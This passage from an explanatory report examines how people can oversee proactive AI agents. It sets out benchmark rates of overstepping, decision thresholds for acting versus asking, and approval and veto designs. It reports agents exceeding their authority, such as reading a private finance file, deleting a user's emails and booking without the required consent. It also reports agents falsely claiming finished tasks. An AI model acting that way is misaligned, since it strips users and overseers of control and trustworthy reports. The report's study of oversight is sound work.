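| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall, though it helped one model and hurt another. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of completed runs, so finishing the job was not a sign of restraint. Some agents overstepped without finishing. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked to find a sales target in its workspace, searched the user's home directory, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps.

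In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included a vague request, an out-of-date instruction and a tempting item next to the one the user had asked about. Several of these come from the user's own words or settings, so the 19.2% includes failures to specify limits properly as well as failures to follow them.

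Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around situations known to encourage overstepping. Their data therefore don't support, for everyday use, their statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. Other features of the test may have made the rate too low. The judge, another AI model, looked only for listed actions and could have missed others, and no run was meant to last longer than five minutes. A human checker agreed with the judge's verdict on overstepping in 97 of 100 runs.

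Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The gap remained after controlling for model, harness, effort level and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easy to see. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it asked only after it had first overstepped. As an escalation condition, "check with me" is therefore weaker than an instruction that names the action the agent must not take before it has an answer.

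Staying within limits in one trial is also poor evidence that an agent will do so in the next. When the team ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of task-agent pairs.

### The instruction that disappeared

One pressure in the benchmark is so much material that an agent loses track of an early detail that sets its limits. Something like this seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to "Confirm before acting", and then watched it rapidly delete messages from her inbox. In her post, which IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces, she says she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

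A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent's software compresses the earlier material so that it can continue. Yue thought that her large inbox had triggered this compression, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, and her instruction to wait was apparently lost. The cause isn't certain, because she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but thought she might have missed one.

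The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only an attempt to delete them.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. That test could not have exposed a fault that appears only when the context window fills up. A supervisor should test standing instructions with as much mail, and for as long a session, as the agent will face in use.

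Yue's rule was part of the text the agent was processing. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to make instructions binding: developers can train the agent to respond to them, build checks into how it selects actions, or restrict it from outside with access limits or monitors that halt it. A mail connection without permission to delete would have protected the inbox even after the agent lost its instruction. Such a limit is a hard constraint because it removes an option no matter how confident the agent is in its prediction.

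External limits work only for things that ordinary software can recognise, such as a deletion, a payment or an address outside the organisation. Many boundaries are harder to draw. In one AuthorizationBench task, a musician asked an AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venues, the cities and the ticket tier. The human checker thought this went beyond the request, but the AI judge did not. No permission setting could have resolved that disagreement, so the supervisor still has to rely partly on the AI agent's reading of the instructions.

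### Is control in advance an illusion?

Written instructions and regular reviews can look like control without providing any. An organisation could file its instructions, sign off the inspection reports and satisfy a regulator while the agent does much as it would have done anyway. Baum and colleagues reply that it is possible to tell instructions that give reasons from a box-ticking document, and reading the record for patterns from merely keeping one. They add that a supervisor who treated the process as a formality remains answerable. They acknowledge that none of this prevents an illusion of control, and claim only that it makes the illusion identifiable.

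Under their definition of control, an agent follows a reason only if changing the reason would change its behavior. The group leader could therefore test the confidentiality rule by giving the agent the same ten requests for a manuscript, once with the rule and once without it. If the agent sends seven manuscripts without the rule and none with it, the rule is having an effect. If it sends three either way, the rule probably has very little effect. If it sends none either way, the agent is cautious for some other reason, and the test doesn't show whether the rule works.

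Ten requests are too few to establish that the rule is reliable. An agent that leaks a manuscript in one case out of five would get through ten tests without a leak about 11% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true leak rate is below 1%, the supervisor would need about 300 tests that resemble the agent's real work, with no leaks in any of them.

Inspection has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent handles 1,200 messages a week and four of them disclose something confidential. A supervisor who reads 60 messages at random has only a 19% chance of seeing any of the four. If all four have attachments, filtering the record for attachments sent outside the group would work much better. The record should come from the mail server, not the agent's own summary, because Baum and colleagues cite tests in which live agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed that they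 hadn't.

Their answer works best for harm that builds up slowly. If students are getting too few meetings, the supervisor can find the pattern on Friday and correct it the following week. The answer is much weaker for a manuscript sent to a competitor on Monday, because identifying the failure afterwards, or who must answer for it, cannot undo the disclosure. For actions like that, people have control in advance only if something stops the agent before it acts, whether an external limit or an escalation condition that it reliably obeys.

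Baum and colleagues are stricter about high-risk uses. They think current agents probably don't meet their conditions, which include translating instructions faithfully and keeping readable records. If so, organisations should postpone those uses until agents do. A supporter of such systems could reply that the human staff they replace also misread instructions and keep poor records. Whether to postpone then depends on how agents and staff compare in a particular job, which a philosophical account can't determine.

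### Tight limits and loose ones

Every limit also blocks some actions that the supervisor would have welcomed. Suppose the secretary agent wants to send 40 attachments a week, four of which are confidential. The group leader needs two minutes to check each one that it holds back, and she never makes a mistake. She might choose among three rules:

| Rule | Attachments held | Her time (minutes) | Confidential files sent |
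|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hold files from the manuscripts folder | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Hold every attachment | 40 | 80 | 0 |

The middle rule prevents three leaks for 20 minutes' work, but misses a manuscript that someone saved in another folder. Preventing that last leak takes another hour. The extra hour may be worthwhile for unpublished results but would not be for lunch menus, so it makes sense to set limits separately for each kind of action. The table also overstates how well the strictest rule works, because someone who checks 40 attachments a week, nearly all of them harmless, is likely to start approving them without looking.

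Tight limits do more harm when a machine is supposed to act ahead. It is given initiative so that it can respond to needs nobody listed, and it cannot do that if it may do only what its instructions list. If no aircraft could change sector without an order, the naval planner would be safe but not much use. With no limits at all, it could move every aircraft out of the north because of one forecast. The commander's rule about the northern sector avoids both extremes by protecting one thing that matters and leaving the planner free to move the other three aircraft.

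Supervisors can also start with tight limits and relax them as the agent's record improves. But weeks without a mistake are evidence only about the conditions of those weeks, as Yue's test inbox shows. The case for relaxing a limit is stronger when the agent has already handled the same kind of action at full volume and a mistake would be easy to reverse. Supervisors could therefore let an agent archive old newsletters early on, but let it delete mail only much later or never.

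## Choosing whether to wait, ask, suggest or act

An agent with permission to change a train ticket still has to decide, each time it predicts a need, whether to change the ticket, suggest a change, ask a question or wait. Any of these can be a mistake. Someone has to reverse an unwanted change, a needless question breaks a person's concentration, and waiting may leave a real need unmet.

### The expected-value rule

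In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz set out a rule for making this choice in mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the program can start the next step. The program estimates the probability that the user has a particular goal. It uses this to calculate the expected value of doing nothing, asking the user and acting, then picks the option with the highest value.

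Horvitz's group at Microsoft built the rule into LookOut, an add-on for the company's email program. When the user opened a message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. At a higher probability, it asked whether to make an appointment, and at a still higher one, it opened the calendar and filled in the details for the user to correct. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing.

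To compare acting with doing nothing, the program needs a value for each of four outcomes, because it may or may not act and the user may or may not have the goal. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, then

expected value of acting = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted one).

The value of doing nothing has the same form. The two are equal at a threshold probability:

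threshold = harm of an unwanted action ÷ (harm of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one).

If an unwanted action does twice as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when p, the probability that the person wants the action, is above two thirds. The threshold is higher when the person is concentrating on another task, because an interruption then does more harm. Being in a hurry lowers it, since the person loses more if needed help doesn't come. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the thresholds directly.

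### How undo changes the thresholds

Suppose the research-group leader with the secretary agent is at a meeting in another city and has a ticket for the 17:00 train. The agent sees that the meeting is running late and estimates a probability p that she will need a later train. It has permission to change her ticket. The values below are invented:

| Choice | Value if she needs the later train | Value if she doesn't | Expected value |
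|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask her | 7 | −1 | −1 + 8p |
| Change the ticket | 10 | −20 | −20 + 30p |

Asking interrupts her, which counts as a loss of 1. If she needs the train, asking gains 8 instead of 10 before subtracting that loss, because the best seats may go before she replies. Asking is better than silence when p is above 0.125, and changing the ticket is better than asking only when p is above 19/22, or about 0.86. The agent should therefore ask when p is between those two figures.

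If the railway lets passengers switch back to their original train, a mistaken change loses only 4, for the trouble of reversing it, so acting is worth −4 + 14p. The threshold for asking stays at 0.125, but the threshold for acting falls from 0.86 to 0.5.

The agent can therefore reasonably act on much weaker evidence when undo is available. At p = 0.6 it will change the ticket and be wrong four times in ten. That is acceptable only if she can get her old seat back. If another passenger has taken it, acting at p = 0.6 was worth −2, while asking would have been worth 3.8. Even if undo fails only one time in ten, a mistaken change is worth −5.6 on average and the threshold for acting rises to about 0.61.

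The agent's estimate of p also has to be accurate. An agent that estimates p at 0.9 will change a non-refundable ticket. But if she needs the later train in only 70% of such cases, acting is worth 1 on average, while asking is worth 4.6.

### Actions that no benefit can justify

A calculation like this can justify almost anything if the expected benefit is large enough. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, prevent this by removing some actions before the agent compares values. Their model, part of a survey of the field, has four modes:

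- silent, in which the agent does nothing visible but keeps observing;
- ask, in which it seeks information, a preference or permission;
- assist, in which it offers information, a suggestion or a draft that the person can reject;
- act, in which it uses tools, commits resources or changes something outside the conversation.

The agent may consider an action only if a record of permissions allows it and the probability of a severe loss is below a fixed limit. Suppose the group leader's university forbids agents to spend more than €200 without approval. The agent then can't consider buying a €250 ticket on its own, however useful the ticket would be. If it instead treated the rule as a penalty of 50 points, it would buy the ticket whenever it expected to gain more than 50 points.

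The record changes only when the system has verified that the person gave, altered or withdrew permission. If the group leader accepts 20 suggested ticket changes in a row, the agent may conclude that she likes its suggestions, but it is still not allowed to change the next ticket by itself. When it doesn't know whether it has permission, it can ask. The calculation also excludes escalation conditions, because the agent must escalate when one is met.

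Among the actions that remain, Tang and colleagues compare

task benefit + long-term benefit − interruption − questioning − errors and their reversal − loss of privacy,

with a weight on each term. Long-term benefit counts only if the user endorses it, so an agent can't credit itself for making someone use it more. The person or organisation can also cap the total for a cost, for example by allowing only so much interruption in a day.

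Suppose the agent in the ticket example can also assist by filling in the change and leaving the group leader to confirm it, which is worth −3 + 12p. With a non-refundable ticket, the agent should now ask when p is between 0.125 and 0.5, prepare the change when p is between 0.5 and about 0.94, and make the change itself only above that. Adding a good way to suggest therefore raises the threshold for acting from 0.86 to 0.94. With a working undo, all three options are equally good at 0.5 and acting is best above it, so preparing the change is never the single best choice. Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a single decision, and they warn that asking, assisting and acting can't always be ranked from cautious to bold.

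### Why waiting and asking have value

In the ticket example, staying silent had a value of zero because the agent had only one chance to decide. An agent can usually wait, learn more and decide again, so Tang and colleagues include the value of those later decisions in the value of staying silent.

Suppose that at 14:00 the probability that the group leader needs the later train is 0.6, and that an updated agenda at 15:00 will either raise it to 0.85 or rule out the need. The agenda has a 71% chance of raising it. If undo works, the agent gets these values:

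- changing the ticket at 14:00: −4 + 14 × 0.6 = 4.4
- waiting, then changing it only if the probability rises: 0.71 × (−4 + 14 × 0.85) = 5.6

An agent that used 0.5 as its threshold for acting would change the ticket at 14:00 and lose 1.2 points on average. Waiting is better unless the delay would lose more than that, perhaps because the later train is filling up. With a non-refundable ticket, the same calculation gives 3.8 points for asking at 14:00 and 4.1 for waiting and asking only if necessary. The 0.3-point gain comes entirely from the questions the agent no longer needs to ask.

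Agents can also wait until the person is free. Horvitz's group found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready to schedule anything, so LookOut delayed its offers longer for longer messages. While it waits, an agent can do the work in the background and present it later, as long as doing so doesn't commit the person to anything.

The answer to a question is useful information only if it could change what the agent does next. If the group leader's reply can't affect which train she takes, asking just interrupts her. Tang and colleagues add that a question can still be worth asking out of politeness.

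Questions also lose value when people don't answer them. If the group leader ignores half of the agent's messages during meetings, and an ignored question leads to no change, asking is worth −1 + 4p. The threshold for changing a non-refundable ticket then drops from 0.86 to 0.73. The rule therefore has the agent take more risks without approval when its supervisor is busiest and least likely to notice a mistake. A designer who doesn't want that has to forbid the action outright.

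*PRISM* (2026) separately estimates the probability that the person needs help and the probability that they would accept it, which a single p combines. Someone in the middle of a difficult proof may need a correction but not want one yet. *PRISM* also weights false alarms and missed needs differently, and it uses its slower, more careful reasoning only for cases close to the threshold, where a small error in the estimate would change the decision.

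These ideas are still uncommon in products. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) checked the public documentation of five widely used coding agents and found none that clearly described calculating how disruptive an interruption would be or treating silence as a deliberate choice. Most could start work on a schedule or after a set event, which determines when the agent runs but not whether its result deserves a developer's attention. The agents may have undocumented features, and the researchers note that some products outside software development adjust to feedback or to whether the user is present.

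### How well current agents time their help

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested timing separately from content. Groups of two to four people discussed research or planned a trip or event in a typed chat. The participants then wrote factual messages, such as hotel prices, that an AI could usefully have contributed, and marked the best point and the range of acceptable points for each one. The researchers collected 384 messages from 35 conversations among 89 people.

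The researchers gave the finished messages to 15 AI models in 28 configurations. In the live version of the test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and had to decide at each turn whether to post the message, with no chance to take it back.

| Who chose the moment | Matched a participant's ideal turn | Fell within a participant's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
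| Models, live but shown the next five turns | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, shown the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People from outside the group, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The models could usually recognise a good moment in hindsight but not when it came. Their typical mistake was to speak too soon. In the live test, 46.4% of their messages came before any participant's acceptable range had begun, and only 1.0% came after every range had ended. Wang and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons the tested models gave for speaking. In 92.8% of cases, the reason was only that the message was relevant at that point. In 0.14%, the tested model explicitly considered waiting for a better moment.

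The test's format partly explains this haste. Participants placed their messages about halfway through a conversation on average, and the median conversation had 52 turns. A model with only a 3% chance of wrongly speaking at each turn would have a better than even chance of speaking by turn 25. The outsiders faced the same difficulty, and 39.7% of their messages were also too early. The comparison between people and models is uncertain. The outsiders placed only 192 messages, so their 23.7% has a margin of error of about six points either way, while the best model configuration reached 32.8%. The participants themselves chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages.

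Agents in ordinary use must also find the work, do it and decide how far to go without approval. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tests all of this in Proactivity-Gym, a set of ten simulated situations that each last seven to ten days. For each task, simulated users differ in whether they want the agent to prepare something quietly, suggest it or carry it out. Some opportunities have already passed, and for those the right response is to do nothing.

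The researchers tested 23 set-ups, each combining one of nine models with one of three kinds of agent software. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 65.1 out of 100 for finding and doing useful work. It scored only 51.7% on scheduling, which meant putting urgent work first and postponing competing work, and it chose the user's preferred degree of intervention 52.4% of the time. Every other model scored below 20% on scheduling and between 39% and 51% on the degree of intervention.

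Skill at the work only weakly predicted the other scores, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.34 across runs. The main tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off, which may have lowered the scores. But when the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol more reasoning, its score for useful work rose from 50.0 to 58.9, while its scores for trust, including the degree of intervention, levelled off. AI judges rated Claude Opus 5 at least 4.6 out of 5 for how understandable and competent it seemed, although it did too much or too little in nearly half of the cases. A company that relied on such judges could easily miss these errors.

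Broad instructions make timing harder. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tests systems that watch video and decide when to help. In one condition, the system is told what kind of help to give. In the other, it is given only a standing role and must also work out which events matter. Training the part that decides on timing raised F1, a score that combines the share of interventions that were right with the share of needs met, by 11.94 points in the first condition but only 4.73 in the second. Another system in the comparison, Dispider, made fewer unwanted interventions in one condition, but it did so by hardly helping at all, and its F1 was only 1.09%.

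If every case in a benchmark calls for help, an agent that always speaks will look good. Half of the 3,244 cases in *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), all taken from group conversations, therefore call for silence. In the paper's method, the agent first checks whether the group has hit a problem, such as a forgotten deadline or a circular argument, and speaks only if it finds one. This method beat ordinary chat responses with all five models tested. An ordinary chat model just writes the next message, so much of the gain may come from giving the model a clear option to say nothing.

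### Whether the decision needs a language model

To decide when to help, a machine has to check the situation constantly, and after most checks it should say nothing. Running a large language model each time is slow and expensive. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, instead used a much smaller program that represents a person's computer activity as a network. Each event, such as editing a file, links to the file, website or application involved, so repeated work on one file forms a pattern. The program predicts whether the latest event calls for help and which items the help should concern. A language model writes a suggestion only when the program predicts that help is needed.

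Liu and colleagues compared nine ways of making the decision on recorded desktop activity. They measured how often each method scored an event that required help above one that didn't, where guessing would achieve 50%. The small program achieved 73.8%, and the best language model achieved 66.8%. The small program took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, while the language models took 40 to 3,927. It took 14 milliseconds on a laptop, so the constant monitoring could stay on the user's own machine.

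When the same small program controlled 14 different language models, their F1 scores for suggestions rose by an average of 16.7 points. Better timing accounts for only a small part of that gain. With the rest of the system unchanged, letting the program choose when to make suggestions, rather than making one after every event, added 3.2 points. Supplying the right files and websites instead of random ones added 8.6 points.

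So the decision didn't need a language model on this test, but the evidence has limits. The language models tested had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The benchmark's test set had only 233 events, according to Tang and colleagues, so luck could have affected the seven-point lead. The small program's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by about 33 percentage points on average. It can rank events by how much they warrant help, but a designer would have to correct its probabilities before using them in Horvitz's rule.

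### How people respond to unrequested help

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the CHI human-computer interaction conference in 2025, tested an assistant that offers programmers suggestions without being asked. In the study, 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The standard version waited until the programmer had been idle for five seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or interaction, but it responded at once when the code produced an error. The second version could also show how a suggestion would change the code. The third waited only five seconds between suggestions and offered five at a time instead of three.

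| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed | Participants who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With a preview of changes | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three versions helped people finish more of the work, but fewer than half of those who got frequent suggestions wanted to keep them. Several called the assistant distracting or annoying. A company that measured only output would have missed these complaints, and its customers might have switched the feature off.

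The study can't show how much of the improvement came from proactivity, because the ordinary assistant also had no access to the programmer's code. Participants had to copy or describe whatever they wanted help with. A chat assistant that could read the code but waited for questions might have produced much of the same improvement. The frequent version also lacked some of the guidance that shaped the other versions' suggestions, so frequency may not be the only reason people disliked it.

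Unrequested help can also make people feel less capable. *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) tested this with short written scenarios about an AI assistant. In one, a programmer who is taking longer than usual over a new feature asks the assistant for help. In others, the assistant offers help unprompted. Proactive help reduced people's sense of their own competence more than requested help did, and this made them less satisfied with the system. Unrequested help from colleagues can similarly threaten the recipient's sense of independence and competence, according to research described in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025).

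An earlier experiment suggests when this happens. Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023), in *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*, found that 199 software developers felt more threatened by help the agent started, and were less willing to accept it, only when the agent was more competent than they were. If the finding holds outside the experiment, better agents could meet more resistance even as their suggestions become more useful. But the developers spent only a few minutes imagining an assistant from written scenarios, and its help saved them no time. People who have worked with one for months may react differently.

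Oh and colleagues asked 30 people familiar with AI agents to judge similar scenarios. Only 26.7% of responses accepted correct help that competed with work in progress, while 97.8% accepted help prepared overnight, even if it needed correcting in the morning. When immediate help would take just ten minutes to review and put no deadline at risk, 64.4% still preferred to get it later. People seem to strongly dislike being interrupted, which strengthens the case for agents that work quietly and wait to present the result.

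The same participants followed an agent that arranged review sessions for a language class. The user had told it always to ask first. On one day it complied, but two days later it booked a free slot without asking. The booking was correct and caused no conflict. In scenarios like this one, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting such a preference, and rose by only 1.27 when it started again. After one lapse between two periods of good behaviour, trust ended at 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start. The ticket example leaves out this loss of trust. If the group leader wanted the agent to ask, even a correct change could make her less willing to rely on it next time.

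### Why acceptance rates mislead

Companies can easily count how often users accept an agent's suggestions, but a high acceptance rate doesn't mean the agent has chosen its moments well. Suppose a person needs help at 20 of 100 moments. A cautious agent makes suggestions only at the five most obvious ones, and the person accepts them all. A second agent makes 30 suggestions, and the person accepts 18. The cautious agent has the higher acceptance rate, 100% compared with 60%, but it missed 15 of the 20 moments when the person needed help, while the second agent missed only two.

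Which agent is better depends on how disruptive interruptions are. If a useful suggestion adds 7 points and an unwanted one subtracts 1, the cautious agent scores 35 and the talkative one 114. If each unwanted suggestion subtracts 12 points, because the person is doing work that takes a long time to resume, the talkative agent's score falls to −18, although the acceptance rates are the same in both cases.

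Acceptance rates can also miss indirect benefits. Chen and colleagues point out that a programmer may ignore a suggestion and still get an idea from it. And the rate can rise just because an agent shows fewer suggestions. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a two-month study of a coding assistant that learned from feedback when to delay its suggestions. The acceptance rate rose from 4.9% to 18.6%, and the assistant generated far fewer unused suggestions, but the figures don't show how many useful ones it held back.

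An agent can see when a person rejects a poor suggestion, but if it stays silent, it usually gets no feedback on whether the person wanted help. Tang and colleagues warn that an agent trained to maximise acceptance will come to favour moments when people readily say yes, and may overlook other people who would have benefited. Its records will then seem to support ignoring them.

Predicting that someone is about to fail isn't enough to justify stepping in, because helping can make things worse. Suppose an agent intervenes in 30 tasks because it predicts they will fail, when 18 would have failed and 12 would have succeeded. If it rescues six of the 18 but spoils eight of the 12, two more tasks fail than if it had not intervened, even though most of its predictions were right.

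An agent can find out how often it misses a need by asking at some randomly chosen moments when it would normally stay silent. Suppose the secretary agent would stay silent at 1,000 moments because it judged the chance of a need to be only 5% at each. It picks 100 of them at random and asks anyway, and the group leader wants help in 15. The true rate is then probably nearer 15% than 5%, and 15% is above the 12.5% at which asking becomes worthwhile. But with only 100 questions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the agent would need more trials before changing its threshold.

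Researchers in mobile health already randomise whether an app sends a prompt at a given moment and compare what people do next, such as whether they go for a walk. An's survey of always-on assistants, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, notes that general-purpose agents have no comparable, validated measure of success. People may accept a suggestion without benefiting from it, and the benefit of a good reminder may appear only weeks later. Randomising is also a poor way to decide when a mistake could have serious consequences. An agent can reasonably withhold spreadsheet tips at random, but a naval planning system can't do the same with warnings about smugglers' boats, so its designers would have to run that experiment in simulation.

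## Approving, vetoing and undoing actions

After a machine chooses an action, the supervisor can approve it beforehand, veto it during a built-in delay or reverse it afterwards. Suppose the naval planner wants to move a patrol aircraft south:

| Control | What the machine shows | What the commander does | If the commander does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (management by consent) | A proposal to move the aircraft, with the reasons | Approves, changes or rejects it | The aircraft stays where it is |
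| Veto window (management by exception) | A notice that the aircraft will leave in five minutes | Objects, or lets the time run out | The aircraft leaves |
| Undo | A report that the aircraft has left, with a way to recall it | Recalls it, or lets it fly on | The aircraft flies on, and eventually a recall comes too late |

Undoing an action gives the commander the most time to spot a mistake, provided the last recoverable point hasn't passed. A veto or a recall also has to reach the machine and work. Summer Yue's attempts to stop her email agent from her phone neither reached it nor worked. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a fatal crash at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. While landing an Airbus A300, the copilot accidentally switched on a mode that makes the aircraft climb away. The crew kept trying to land, but the autopilot of that time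 did not give way when pilots pushed against it with the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

### Why pilots approved the wrong actions

Management by consent works only if the person understands what they are agreeing to. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, and each descent contained a different conflict. In some descents the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automated flight systems were going to carry out the instruction inappropriately.

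The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, rather than scan all their instruments. With some flight computers, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude limits already entered for the descent. A pilot who checks only that the new runway has appeared will miss the deletion. Poor layout makes errors even harder to notice. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page that would have revealed an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking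 numbers.

This weakness matters more with machines that act ahead, so an approval screen should list everything the action will change, including side effects. If the planner proposes "move aircraft 2 south", the commander may approve it without noticing that the move also cancels a search in the north.

### Consent or exception, and how often to ask

Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared the two arrangements in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones manually, by consent or by exception. The machine's advice was always right for half of them and right 95% of the time for the others. People performed clearly better with management by consent than with manual control or management by exception. The effects of consent on workload, awareness and trust varied with the number of drones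 and the quality of the advice. Four drones produce far fewer decisions than a present-day AI agent, so the result supports consent only where requests are fairly rare.

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) examined how often a planning program should ask an operator to consider a new plan. One person supervised a group of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. When the program had a plan it rated better than the current one, it could light up a button and sound an alert, but only once every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The operator could accept the plan, reject it or try to change it. If the operator did nothing, the vehicles kept to the last approved plan.

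In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), more frequent prompts to replan raised the operators' workload and lowered the performance of the whole system. Operators who ignored the prompts and requested new plans at their own rapid pace also did worse than those who worked with the planner. At least a third of operators ignored the set intervals, and about 35% found the planner frustrating.

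One remedy is to let people choose the interval, which Clare and colleagues tried with 29 participants. Each completed three 15-minute sessions, which started with the same three intervals as before. Participants could use a dial to set the interval anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. They used the dial in 62% of sessions but tended to stay near the starting value. The median interval over a session remained at 30 seconds in sessions that began at 30, and at 45 in those that began at 45. It fell to 93 seconds in sessions that began at 120, so some people chose more frequent prompts. Performance was again lower in sessions that began with more frequent prompts. The designer's default therefore had a large effect even though participants could change it.

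A system can ask for approval less often and still keep the person involved. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues experimented with the same planning system and found that human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, though not on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan and approved it as a whole, but had to approve every weapon launch separately because it had the gravest consequences. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves, exchanged them when that helped, and decided when to refuel.

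### When a veto window is long enough

Suppose a machine announces each action five minutes before carrying it out, and the supervisor takes two minutes on average to review one. That sounds like plenty of time. But when several announcements arrive close together, the windows of the later ones may close before the supervisor gets to them. A simple queue model gives the share of reviews that finish in time:

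share = 1 − exp(−(μ − λ)T)

Here μ is the number of reviews the supervisor can finish in an hour of steady work (30), λ is the number of requests per hour, T is the window in hours (one twelfth), and exp(x) means e to the power x.

The formula follows from the supervisor's workload. The supervisor is busy for a fraction λ/μ of the time, so a new request has a 1 − λ/μ chance of finding nobody ahead of it. In this model, the chance that the next review to finish is the new request's own is also 1 − λ/μ, however long the request has waited. Reviews finish at a rate of μ an hour, so the new request's review finishes at a rate of μ × (1 − λ/μ), which is μ − λ. For an event with this constant rate, the chance that it hasn't happened after time T is exp(−(μ − λ)T). Subtracting this from 1 gives the share of reviews that finish in time.

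At 10 requests an hour, μ − λ is 20. Multiplied by one twelfth, that is 1.67, and 1 − exp(−1.67) is 81%.

| Requests an hour | Share of time spent reviewing | Reviews finished within 5 minutes | Actions an hour that start before the review ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 81% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 67% | 57% | 8.7 |
| 25 | 83% | 34% | 16.5 |

Doubling the requests from 10 to 20 an hour more than quadruples the number of actions that go unreviewed. At 20 an hour, the supervisor is still free a third of the time, so the supervisor or a manager watching may not think the arrangement has failed.

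The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that one supervisor takes them in order, does nothing else, and finishes each review even after its window has closed. It also assumes that many reviews are short and a few are very long. This last assumption matters a great deal. If every review took exactly two minutes, the shares would be 97% at 10 requests an hour and 75% at 20. Other departures from the model lower the shares, because a storm warning may lead the planner to announce four moves at once, and a commander has other work.

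Under the original assumptions, finishing 95% of reviews in time would require a nine-minute window at 10 requests an hour and an 18-minute window at 20. A five-minute window could never achieve 95%, because 8% of reviews take longer than five minutes even when no other requests are waiting. One option is to start the clock only when the supervisor opens the notice, so that an unopened notice blocks the action just as a pending request for approval would.

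That change replaces the risk with delay. In the same model, the average time from a request's arrival to a decision is three minutes at 10 requests an hour and six minutes at 20. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents waiting for people already account for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Reading everything would not be practical either. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

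### A thousand targets in a day

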